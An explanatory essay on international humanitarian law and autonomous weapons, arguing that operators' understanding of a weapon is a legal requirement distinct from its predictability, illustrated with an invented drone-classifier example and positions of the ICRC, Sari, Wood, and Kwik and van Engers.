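# Operator understanding of AI weapons as a legal requirement distinct from predictability

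## What is the difference between a predictable weapon and one its operator understands?

In the debate over autonomous weapons, operator understanding means how well the people using a weapon know what it will do, where it will fail and why. Predictability means how well anyone could forecast the weapon's behaviour and effects with the best available information. A weapon can be predictable, because the engineers who tested it can forecast its behaviour closely, even if the soldier who switches it on does not understand it.

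The law of armed conflict is also called international humanitarian law (IHL). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes it, argues that both the soldier and the engineers must understand a weapon for its use to be lawful. Researchers at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have made similar arguments.

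### The weapon and the people around it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. ICRC (2026) uses a similar definition and concludes that, because sensor readings trigger the strike, the user cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where.

That definition requires neither artificial intelligence nor the absence of humans. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* includes weapons that an operator can override, so long as they can select and engage targets without further input. Governments still argue over the wording, mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW expert group). The chair's version, which Sari (2026) quotes in a paper on target selection, describes weapons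 joined to components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention.

Such a weapon needs an encoded description of what to strike. This target profile is the generalized sensor pattern, such as a shape or a heat signature, that triggers the use of force. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British advocacy group Article 36, proposed the concept as a building block for defining these weapons. In a later podcast episode, *Target profiles and labels*, the group described the profile as a kind of model of the target and one of the main ways users relate to the system. An anti-vehicle mine has about the simplest profile possible, a weight above some threshold. A soldier who lays one to destroy tanks does not understand it unless he or she knows that anything heavy enough, including a loaded bus, will set it off.

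An engineer chose the mine's threshold and can look it up. Many newer weapons contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical model to data, typically a large set of labelled images. Nobody writes down the rule this component follows. Its developers can measure how often it is right, but they usually cannot tell from inspecting the model which pattern it relies on.

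Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomy in weapons is old, and that the new and urgent issue is the spread of machine learning into a wider range of operations than earlier, more bounded systems covered. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for developmental testing, says that black-box components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". It also acknowledges that the Pentagon's models and measures for teams of humans and autonomous machines are neither comprehensive nor mature. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) likewise lists the black-box problem as a technological risk, along with biased and poor-quality data.

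The operator activates, supervises or stops the weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Sari notes, defines an operator simply as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The commander plans or orders the attack and may never touch the controls. "User" covers both operator and commander. The legal reviewer assesses the weapon before it enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (the source of the advocacy group Article 36's name) requires states that have joined the protocol, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, to check whether they could use a new weapon lawfully.

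Some autonomous weapons keep a human supervisor who can call off a strike. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, the ICRC lists what that person needs: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control for doing so. It also warns that supervision is not a complete solution, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A supervisor who doesn't know when the weapon tends to be wrong can stop a strike but has no particular reason to do so. Engineering remedies can make this worse. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, point out that redundancy measures meant to guard against accidents can make the system more complex or weaken the operator's oversight of it.

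### Two properties, and two kinds of predictability

People in this debate have used the relevant words loosely. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI and transparency, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of transparency. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at UNIDIR, wrote *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) to clarify predictability and understandability. When UNIDIR announced the report in *Mystery Machines* (2020), it noted "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable. In a list of its publications (2021), UNIDIR wrote that AI should "do what we expect it to do" and do so "for intelligible reasons". The first half is predictability and the second is understandability, and whether a system meets either standard depends largely on who "we" are.

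Holland Michel further divides predictability into technical and operational. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability is how well anyone can anticipate the system's individual actions on a particular occasion. He gives the example of a drone that maps the inside of a tunnel network. The drone may be very reliable, but nobody outside knows what is in the tunnels, so nobody can predict which way it will turn or what it will do when it gets there. Some operational unpredictability is therefore inherent in autonomy, because militaries want autonomous systems for situations that no one has planned out in advance.

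The ICRC uses "predictability" differently, which causes confusion. In a working paper for the CCW expert group, ICRC (2019) judged predictability from the user's position, calling the consequences of using autonomous weapons unpredictable "because of uncertainty for the user" about the specific target and about the timing and location of the attack. The ICRC now proposes a treaty ban on "unpredictable" weapons, by which it means weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of the use of force, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). An engineer could object that such a weapon is predictable, and both would be right by their own definitions. It seems cleaner to keep "predictability" for what the best-informed person can forecast and to ask separately what the operator knows.

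The two kinds of predictability are reduced by quite different things. For technical predictability, the main problem is data. Spazian and colleagues list the common faults: incomplete data, poor data, false data, and a mismatch between development data and deployment data. All four occur in war, where false data is often deliberate. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, concluded that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform as well in the field as in testing, and that some failures will be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. A component that keeps learning after deployment adds to the problem, because the fielded system is no longer quite the same as the one tested. Even a system that matches its test results in the field may disappoint if the testers measured something of little use to the mission. For this reason, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises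 the Pentagon to keep revising its metrics.

According to the ICRC, operational predictability falls as the task or surroundings grow more complex and as the weapon gets more freedom in time and space. A munition that searches one empty valley for ten minutes is much easier to predict than one that searches a province overnight. Prediction is also harder when machines interact with one another. Hidden interactions inside a system, or between the drones of a swarm, can set off feedback loops that nobody designed, and Spazian and colleagues think this is more likely where the systems rely on machine learning. Users can restrict the area, payload or functions that the weapon may use, and each restriction rules out some possible outcomes. But to choose sensible restrictions, they need to know what they are guarding against.

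Understandability depends on the person as well as the machine. According to Spazian and colleagues' summary of *The Black Box, Unlocked*, an operator's ability to understand and anticipate a system depends on many outside factors, including the operator's own capacity for understanding and the character of the environment. They therefore say that neither understandability nor predictability is static or universally measurable. What the developer of an image classifier understands about it does not help a tired reservist with two days' training unless somebody passes that knowledge on. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a given task in the hands of a given user.

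So different people need different levels of understanding. UNIDIR's researchers describe a chain of people, from political leaders and developers to commanders, operators and advisers, many of whom make their decisions well before an attack. Before the weapon enters service, testers and legal reviewers need to understand the most. Spazian and colleagues write that they must anticipate how the system will perform in its intended environments, model how it could fail and with what effects, and check that the training and testing conditions closely match the operational ones. They must also evaluate whether the people involved in the planned use could reliably anticipate problems or respond to them, so the review covers the operator's understanding as well as the machine.

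During an attack, the commander and the operator need narrower knowledge that they can use much more quickly, since the operator may have only seconds. They need to know what the weapon is likely to do at that place and time, with those objects in view. After the attack, an investigator needs to find out why the system behaved as it did, and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. The investigator has weeks to do this and can call in the developer.

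UNIDIR's researchers also acknowledge that users at every stage find a weapon harder to understand as the system and its surroundings grow more complex. Requiring them to understand it could therefore give them more responsibility than users of conventional weapons have. Spazian and colleagues consider it an open technical challenge to make weapons sufficiently predictable and understandable, or even to develop metrics for these qualities.

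### Four combinations

Since the properties are separate, a weapon can have both, either or neither.

| | The best-informed people can forecast it | Nobody can forecast it well |
|---|---|---|
| **Its operator understands it** | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, with a trained crew on open sea | A free-floating contact mine |
| **Its operator does not** | A drone with a well-tested image classifier, in the hands of a soldier who knows only its average score | A swarm of armed drones that go on learning after launch |

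*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats antimissile defences as autonomous but not lethal because they target missiles and not people. A ship's antimissile gun fires at small, fast objects heading towards the ship. On the open sea, few things other than missiles fit that description, and a crew can learn the rule in an afternoon. Near a busy airport, the same gun with the same crew might no longer be both predictable and understood.

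An operator can understand a weapon without being able to predict its effects, as with the free-floating mine. Any sailor can grasp that the mine explodes when a hull touches it, but nobody can forecast where the current will take it or whose hull that will be. An operator who understands such a weapon thoroughly may understand, above all, that nobody can control its effects. States restricted these mines as early as 1907, in the eighth Hague Convention, for reasons other than confusion about the mechanism.

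The swarm's operator has no better-informed person to ask. Even designers who know all the code each drone started with may be unable to predict what forty drones will do together after adapting to one another for an hour. Better training would not solve this problem, because no one has an accurate account of the swarm's behavior to teach the operator.

In the remaining case, the drone with the well-tested classifier, someone has knowledge that the operator lacks. This is the case where requiring the operator to understand the weapon achieves something that requiring predictability cannot, and some arithmetic makes this clearer.

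### An invented example: desert and snow

The weapon and all the numbers here are invented. A drone circles over an area until its classifier, a learned component that sorts camera images, identifies an armoured vehicle, and then it attacks. The developers tested the classifier on 1,000 images. They took 900 of them in desert, where it was right 97% of the time, and 100 in snow, where it was right 77% of the time. That makes 27 errors in desert and 23 in snow, or 50 altogether. Overall, then, the classifier was right 95% of the time:

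0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

The engineers know both error rates, but the manual gives only the average. An operator who has read the manual and launches the drone over a snowfield expects one error in 20 but gets nearly one in four.

The classifier performs in snow just as it did in the snow tests, so it has not malfunctioned and is, in Holland Michel's terms, technically predictable. An engineer standing beside the operator could have given the right figure. The manual's figure is also accurate, but it describes a mixture of nine parts desert to one part snow, which does not exist anywhere on the battlefield.

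An operator deciding whether to allow an attack most needs to know how often a *flagged* object is a real target, and on that measure the classifier is worse than "one in four" suggests. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that one object in ten on the snowfield is an armoured vehicle, and that the classifier is equally accurate on armoured vehicles and on everything else. Among 1,000 objects, it flags 77 of the 100 armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 207 of the 900 other objects. Only 77 of the 284 flags, or 27%, are correct. An operator who relied on the 95% figure would expect 95 correct flags and 45 wrong ones, and so would believe that about two in three flags were correct when most are wrong.

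*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) raises a similar concern about real AI-powered weapons. It warns that they may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions, and describes a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and fails in desert. The snowfield example differs in that the engineers knew the weapon's rate in snow, but only because somebody had collected snow images and scored them separately. If they had pooled all 1,000 images, nobody would have known more than the average. The operator would have misunderstood the weapon just as badly, and the engineers would not have predicted its behaviour in snow either.

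To understand this drone, its operator must know the 77% figure and also recognise when it applies, which is easy on a white plain but much harder in slush, in fog or on pale gravel at noon. Researchers call the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong its error boundary, and nothing on the ground marks that line. The operator relies on a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves. Psychologists have tested in experiments how closely such a model can match the real boundary.

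### Behaviour and mechanism

The operator on the snowfield lacked only knowledge of the weapon's behaviour, meaning what it would do there and how often it would be wrong. Knowledge of its mechanism is knowledge of how the network turns the numbers in an image into the label "armoured vehicle". A driver needs to know that a car takes much longer to stop on ice, but not how the anti-lock brakes work.

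The legal argument is mainly about how the weapon behaves. In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC says the law requires human control over a weapon's *effects* "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon at every stage. The operator with the 95% figure misjudged the effects in specific circumstances. SIPRI (2023) likewise describes the debate over unpredictability in terms of what a weapon's design or use allows the user to do. A user could meet this kind of requirement by understanding well when the weapon errs, without knowing how a neural network works.

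Not everyone thinks predictability is enough. Molly Kovite's essay *I, Black Box* (2019) opens with a passage by Liz O'Sullivan, who quit a technology job in protest at her company's work. O'Sullivan wrote that having no answer at all when people ask an autonomous weapon's makers why it killed someone "simply will not do — morally, legally, or practically". Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* suggests a legal requirement of explicability that would prohibit some forms of system functioning outright. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, begins its list of open questions with whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. The ICRC's own current position paper objects to opaque systems that keep the user from explaining an output as well as from predicting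 it.

These demands are stronger for some purposes than for others. The question of why a weapon killed someone can have a behavioural answer, such as that the classifier mistakes long, thin, hot objects for rifles and the man was carrying a length of exhaust pipe. A bereaved family or a court could use that answer. A printout of the network's several million parameters would also be an answer of a kind, but a useless one. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that explainability mainly benefits the people who design and repair these systems, and matters much less to those who deploy them. He also worries that explainability may lead users to think a system is less prone to mistakes than it is.

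Still, an operator needs to understand something about how a system works, as a well-known demonstration from civilian research shows. The computer scientist Sameer Singh described to DevClass an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. Wolves usually appeared against snow in the training pictures, and the network had learned to rely on the snow. It still labelled a picture "wolf" when the researchers hid the animal, but not when they hid the snow. They discovered this by changing the inputs and observing the outputs, without examining the network's internals. Singh compares that method to psychology, and the study of a network's internals to neuroscience.

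They found one small part of how the classifier works, and knowing it is more useful to a user than a long table of scores. Somebody who knows that the classifier responds to snow can predict its mistakes in untested settings, such as a husky on a ski slope or a wolf in summer grass. Similarly, an operator who knew that the drone's classifier relied on the contrast between a warm engine and cool sand would have reason to distrust it on hot gravel at midday, whether or not the engineers had tested it there. An explanation of how the system works belongs in operator training when it is a short, true statement about what the system responds to. Developers do not always have such a statement for a learned component.

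## Does the law of armed conflict already require users to understand their weapons?

No article of the Geneva Conventions or their protocols explicitly requires soldiers to understand a weapon before they use it. Lawyers who think such a duty exists derive it from other rules, which require people to direct attacks at military targets, check what they are attacking and estimate the harm to civilians. They argue that nobody can follow those rules without some idea of what the weapon will do. The argument is good, but it supports a narrower duty than some of its supporters' wording suggests.

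### Rules that presuppose knowledge

Customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined, prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A military objective is, roughly, an object such as a tank that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and van Engers, 2021), a legal analysis of opaque AI in weapons, mentions the M-87 Orkan, a rocket used in the Yugoslav wars. The war crimes tribunal in The Hague regarded it as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb.

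The Orkan's crews may have understood the weapon well, but that would not have made it lawful to fire it at the city. This rule mainly concerns what anyone can predict and control, so by itself it gives little support to a separate duty on operators to understand their weapons.

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which a force can commit even with a very accurate weapon. Kwik and van Engers give the example of firing precision-guided munitions at an entire neighbourhood because one apartment serves as a weapons store. The article covers any attack that the attacker has not directed at a specific military objective, as well as attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited. The attacker's knowledge also matters. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the jurist Jean-François Quéguiner's view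 that attacking on a mere suspicion that the target is military violates the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians and military targets apart.

Knowledge matters most in Article 57, on precautions. It applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are military objectives. They must also refrain from any attack they can expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. When states negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry these duties. Most states now disagree. The British manual, which Sari quotes, extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". The test is whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack.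 An operator who decides where and when to activate a drone seems to meet that test.

Sari divides the duty of verification into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one somebody checked. The second task matters most for learned components. If the information is a classifier's label for an image, assessing its reliability means assessing the classifier in the conditions where it produced the label.

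States disagree about how sure the attacker must be. According to Sari, under the British manual a target gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. In the previous section's invented example of the snowfield drone, only 27% of the drone's flags were correct, but an operator who trusted the average in the drone's manual would have believed that about 68% were. If the flag were the only evidence, the operator would sincerely think that the strike met Norway's standard when it fell far short.

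None of these rules requires success. The drafters of Article 57 considered an absolute duty to ensure that targets were military but rejected it as unrealistic, so the text says "feasible". Kwik and van Engers likewise point out that the law does not penalise people who acted rationally and in good faith but had bad luck or made a reasonable mistake. The law instead relies throughout on foresight, in phrases such as "may be expected to cause" and "anticipated".

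### The ICRC's argument

The fullest case for a duty to understand is the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and since reissued with an executive summary. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law binds people and not machines, so a person must judge whether an attack is lawful.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike.
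3. The user must therefore make the judgement when activating the weapon, and must make it for every strike that the weapon could carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active.
4. Nobody can do that without anticipating what might trigger the weapon and what the effects would be.
5. To activate a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is therefore "tantamount to blind firing".

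Much depends on the claim that users must make the legal judgement when they activate the weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. One could say that it begins only when the weapon selects a particular truck. The ICRC argues for activation partly on the grounds that only humans may make legal assessments and that the weapon, once active, selects targets without them. That will not persuade anyone who thinks a machine may make some of those assessments. The ICRC also compares these weapons to landmines. An amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. This seems the better argument, since it does not assume that only humans may make legal assessments.

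The phrase "every strike" also needs care, because hardly any weapon could meet that standard if it were read literally. The ICRC writes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. Over desert, the invented drone's classifier is right 97% of the time. If one object in ten is an armoured vehicle, then among 1,000 objects it flags 97 armoured vehicles and 27 other objects, so 78% of its flags are correct. If the drone can strike ten times and its errors are independent, the chance that all ten strikes are correct is (97/124)¹⁰, or about 9%.

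Elsewhere in the paper the ICRC uses a milder standard, that users must be able to predict the weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". This fits the treaty much better. The ICRC would reduce the remaining errors by limiting where, when and against what the weapon operates. For example, if the same drone searched an area with as many armoured vehicles as other objects, 97% of its flags would be correct, without any improvement to the classifier. But commanders can deliberately choose such an area only if they know what the classifier tends to mistake for an armoured vehicle.

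In one of the ICRC's examples of an indiscriminate attack, a commander activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers although civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Few lawyers would defend that. In another, the commander activates the weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it. The ICRC calls this attack indiscriminate too, apparently even if every strike happens to hit a military vehicle. This position is close to Quéguiner's point about mere suspicion, which lawyers made about ordinary weapons long before machine learning became a concern, so it is less radical than it may seem.

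The ICRC also says that an opaque system may prevent a human from understanding, predicting or explaining its output at the time of the legal review, at the time of use, or both. A swarm that goes on learning after launch could be opaque to both the reviewer and the user. A reviewer could understand the snowfield drone by asking the engineers for the snow results, but a soldier with a bad manual could not.

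The ICRC makes this remark in its discussion of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. That is a slightly odd place for the soldier's case, because one army's poor manual does not make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC deals with the soldier better a few pages later, under indiscriminate attacks, where it argues that even an acceptable weapon leads to a violation if its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects in the specific circumstances. This second passage is the real legal basis for a duty on the operator, because it applies even when someone else understands the weapon very well.

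### One test or three?

The formula "understood, predicted and explained" comes from the ICRC's position of 12 May 2021, which recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". That wording doesn't specify who must understand the effects. Two years earlier the ICRC had described unpredictability as uncertainty for the user, but an army could have read the 2021 wording as satisfied once its engineers understood the weapon. The current paper closes that gap. It would prohibit weapons that do not allow "a human user" to understand, predict and explain their "functioning and effects", which also demands more than the 2021 wording because that covered only effects.

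The current paper also joins the verbs with "and" in some passages and "or" in others. Taken literally, a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict *and* explain covers any weapon that fails on one of the three counts, while a ban using *or* covers only those that fail on all three. Many readers would probably guess the reverse. If a weapon's crew can forecast its behaviour very well from a table of test results but cannot say why it identified a given object as a radar, only the first wording prohibits the weapon. The inconsistency is probably loose drafting in a position paper, but in a treaty someone would have to decide which meaning applies.

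In the paper's closing pages, the ICRC writes that users must be able to predict the weapon's effects, and that this "entails the ability to understand" how it functions: what its sensors measure, what its target profile is and how it might go wrong. On this reading, the law requires users to predict the weapon's effects, and they need to understand the weapon to do so. Someone who could only repeat a forecast made for other conditions would not know when it no longer applied.

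A requirement for explanation is harder to derive from Articles 51 and 57. An operator who could reliably foresee everything the weapon might hit would have the knowledge those articles call for, even without knowing the reasons. Explanations become necessary after an attack, because states must act against violations, which includes investigating them and preventing a repetition. Kwik and van Engers argue that a state can hardly do this if nobody can find out why the weapon acted as it did. A fault that nobody can identify may also exist in every other copy of the weapon.

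Kwik and van Engers also see a problem for criminal trials. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused knew that the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A user who had no idea what the weapon would do can truthfully deny knowing this, so opacity could protect people who choose to remain ignorant. Kwik and van Engers compare this with *United States v. Coscia*, an American case about market manipulation. The court could establish the trader's intent largely because of testimony that he had asked programmers to build the manipulation into his algorithm. If the algorithm had found the same method by itself while trying to maximise profit, there might have been nothing to convict him of.

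So the formula seems to combine two tests. When activating the weapon, the user must be able to foresee what it will do, which requires some understanding of it. After the attack, the state must be able to explain what happened, and it can take time to do this with the help of engineers and recordings.

### Soldiers already use weapons they do not understand

One objection is that ordinary weapons are also black boxes to their users. A soldier who fires a guided missile usually cannot describe its electronics, and nobody thinks this makes the attack unlawful. If the law required users to know how their weapons work inside, armies would have been breaking it for a very long time.

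The ICRC's reply uses guided munitions as its example. A bomb may find its target by satellite navigation or by following a laser beam. Its user needs to know which, because an enemy can defeat satellite navigation with false signals and laser guidance with smoke. The user doesn't need to know how to build either system. Soldiers have always needed to know how their weapons behave and in what conditions they fail, to use them lawfully or even effectively. The objection rules out a duty to understand the circuitry or the inside of a neural network, but not the more modest duty to know these things.

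The modest duty also seems harder to fulfil when a weapon has a learned component. The conditions that affect a conventional weapon are mostly familiar, such as wind, visibility and distance. According to Kwik and van Engers, the commander of an AI-enabled weapon may also have to consider how many other people and machines are present, whether they are hostile, and how slight changes in the surroundings affect performance. A missile that misses usually lands near its aim point, so its users can keep that point away from a hospital, but a classifier can make a mistake anywhere in the area the weapon is searching.

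A subtler version of the objection compares the weapon to a subordinate. Commanders cannot see inside a corporal's head either, and they send corporals into buildings without knowing what they will meet or do there. This is true, but the corporal, unlike the weapon, is bound by the law. Anyone who opens fire on their own initiative has a personal duty to verify the target, so when the commander cannot foresee what will happen, the law can still rely on the corporal's judgement. The ICRC writes in its summary of the position paper that it is not the weapon system that must comply with the law "but the humans using it".

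### Is prediction enough?

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts that users must be able to predict how their weapons will behave, but doubts that they also need explanations. He begins with existing autonomous weapons, most of which contain little or no AI. A missile that homes in on radar transmissions, or a ship's gun that reacts to the speed and heading of incoming objects, follows rules that a crew can learn. He argues that users can employ such weapons ethically and legally if they know when the weapons will and won't function correctly, and act on that knowledge.

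He extends the point to some systems that really are opaque. In a US military research programme, AI pilots beat humans at several tasks in simulated dogfights, and probably nobody can fully explain their manoeuvres. This opacity does not worry him much, because there are few bystanders in a dogfight between fighter jets. He also thinks that Holland Michel's example of a tunnel-mapping drone proves less than it seems to, since nobody can say in advance what a soldier would do in the tunnels either, and what matters is whether people can predict what the drone will do *given* what it encounters.

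Wood's worry about explanations is partly practical. If no human supervises the weapon after launch, nobody will read an explanation produced during the mission, and a human who does supervise it has very little time to read one. An explanation written beforehand would have to list too many possible combinations of angle, temperature and light for anyone to use it.

Explanations can also mislead. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software highlights the parts of a photograph that a classifier relied on. The highlights that supposedly explain why the picture is a Siberian husky look remarkably similar to those for a transverse flute. A supervisor who saw only the husky explanation might well find it convincing. Wood fears that such displays will persuade armies that anyone with general training can operate any system that provides explanations, when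 they need people who have worked with one system for a long time.

These are good reasons not to make on-screen explanations a legal condition of every attack, but they are not arguments against a duty to understand the weapon, and Wood does not claim they are. His disagreement with the ICRC is about the word "explained". He writes that responsible use of any weapon, even a rifle, demands that people have "a sufficient understanding of the system itself". His own criterion, knowing when the weapon will work and when it won't, is very nearly what operator understanding means.

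Wood's position is weakest where nobody has tested the weapon in the conditions at hand. He relies on training to teach soldiers when a system fails. Instructors can know this for a radar-homing missile, but for a learned component they may have only a list of the conditions that somebody thought to test. Knowing what the classifier responds to lets the soldier predict failures in conditions that are not on the list, as in the wolves and huskies example. Wood allows that knowing the reasons might help soldiers learn the "dos and don'ts" more quickly, but with learned components they may sometimes have no other way to learn them.

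Kwik and van Engers are stricter than Wood about opacity, but their view of the moment of use is close to Wood's. They think it unreasonable to expect commanders to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake. Commanders then need "a reasonable understanding" of how the weapon will work in that situation, and knowing how its inputs affect its behaviour would probably be enough. They want developers to build interpretable models beforehand, find their weaknesses and tell users about them.

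Kwik and van Engers disagree with Wood about weapons that are opaque to everybody. In their view, one could argue that a state cannot use a fully opaque system and still meet all its obligations. Reviewers would have trouble guaranteeing that it was reliable outside the test conditions, commanders could not foresee its effects, and investigators could not trace its errors. The first two objections are about unpredictability, and thorough testing combined with a narrow, stable setting might answer them. A classifier that engineers cannot interpret but have tested on thousands of images of one stretch of open sea may be quite predictable there. The objection about investigations is harder to answer with more testing. Few real systems are fully opaque, though, and Kwik and van Engers distinguish complete black boxes from systems that allow at least a rough ranking of the factors behind a decision.

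### The American position

The United States denies that existing law contains any fixed standard of human control over weapons. On this view, the law sets what people may attack and what care they must take, but not how much of the work a human must do by hand. Some officials and scholars add that automation could improve compliance, since machines do not panic or take revenge. One might think that if the law doesn't require control, it can hardly require the understanding on which control depends.

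The first part of this has a good deal of support. Sari reports that in 2026 the chair of the CCW expert group described human judgement and control as needed to ensure compliance with the law "rather than an obligation" under existing law. Several delegations have objected that the concept is too vague and does not clearly reflect an existing rule. The ICRC concedes that states disagree about what existing rules require, and it wants a new treaty partly for that reason. A sceptic could take the request for a new rule as an admission that the old rules do not go far enough. The ICRC answers that its main proposals follow from existing principles, and that a treaty would make them clear and certain.

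The conclusion about understanding does not follow, however, because the duty to understand comes from the duties to verify targets and weigh expected harm, not from a standard of control. The United States accepts both duties. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* contains a similar duty of verification. Sari notes that the first feasible precaution the manual lists is a review of the "accuracy and reliability" of the information that suggests a target is military. The manual's standard of certainty, an honest belief in good faith, is one of the less demanding, but it still rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". An operator who had no idea how often the weapon was wrong in the conditions at hand, and had no other evidence about the target, would be speculating.

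So the American position defeats the claim that the law already sets a required level of human involvement for every weapon, but it does not change the user's duty of foresight.

### Verification after activation

Sari disputes a different part of the ICRC's argument, which concerns the moment of judgement. He argues that Article 57 requires attackers to verify the specific thing they are about to hit. It is not enough that mobile rocket launchers in general are military objectives, because the object in front of the sensor may be a lorry. In support, he cites national manuals and judgments of international tribunals, one of which refused to infer the status of the people attacked in a zone from the zone's general character.

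The Harpy, an Israeli munition, shows the difficulty of verifying a target before launch. It circles over an assigned area, detects radar transmissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives onto a match. Its users can launch it without knowing where any radar is. They have decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but they have no particular radar to verify. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the verification at activation, or the weighing of civilian harm, which depends on what is next to the target.

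Sari thinks this leaves the ICRC with a dilemma. If humans must make every legal assessment before activation, no weapon that selects its own targets can be lawful, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most states accept. The alternative is to admit that a machine may perform parts of the verification. Sari accepts this, and thinks a machine could do all of the verification where human involvement would remove nearly all the military advantage, provided that it can verify targets well enough and that the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

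The ICRC could partly answer Sari's objection. If a commander knows that everything able to trigger the weapon in a certain stretch of sea is an enemy warship, that judgement already covers whichever ship the weapon eventually strikes. This works only where the area is small, the time is short and civilians are absent, which are roughly the conditions to which the ICRC wants to confine these weapons. In a city, or over several hours, no commander could know this, and Sari's objection holds.

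Even if Sari is right about timing, users still need to understand their weapons. If the machine confirms the target, somebody must first have decided that it could do so reliably enough in those conditions. Sari himself says that the human contribution remains mandatory where it is feasible and would give greater confidence, and nobody can judge whether it would without knowing how reliable the machine is.

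Sari's second example is a system like the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that, according to its manufacturer, uses deep learning to recognise types of target. He imagines such a system searching an area for air-defence launchers and self-propelled guns. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its transmissions, which are what make it a hostile radar, whereas the learned system relies on features that only tend to accompany the right sort of target. How well it verifies targets therefore depends on how closely those features match the legal category. The more of the verification a commander delegates to such a system, the more he or she needs to know about when the features fail to match that category.

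Sari's argument does change the duty in one respect. If verification continues after launch, users still need to understand the weapon at that stage. A supervisor who can still call off the strike must be able to recognise when the weapon has moved into conditions where it is unreliable.

### The duty that survives

The duty to understand a weapon withstands these objections if it is a duty of foresight. People who plan or decide upon an attack must know enough about how the weapon behaves in the conditions they face to form a reasonable expectation of what it will strike and with what effects. If they cannot, they must restrict its use until they can, or use something else. The law does not require them to know how a neural network works or to obtain a reason for each output, and it does not prescribe a fixed amount of human control.

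How much a person needs to know depends on how much that person decides. Kwik and van Engers point out that a legal review can approve a weapon on the condition that commanders follow simple rules about where not to use it. If the snowfield drone came with the instruction "never activate over snow", and the operator obeyed, it would hardly matter that he or she had never heard of the 77%, because the rule would already reflect what the engineers understood. This is probably the most serious challenge to the idea that operators themselves must understand their weapons, and it succeeds in simple settings.

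It works less well in mixed conditions. The rule doesn't clearly cover slush, or a field with snow along its northern edge, so somebody on the spot has to decide whether it applies. The British manual's test of discretion helps show how much understanding an operator needs. One who only presses a button on order, inside an area that others have checked, needs relatively little. One who chooses the area, the time and when to abort needs much more, because those choices are part of deciding on the attack.

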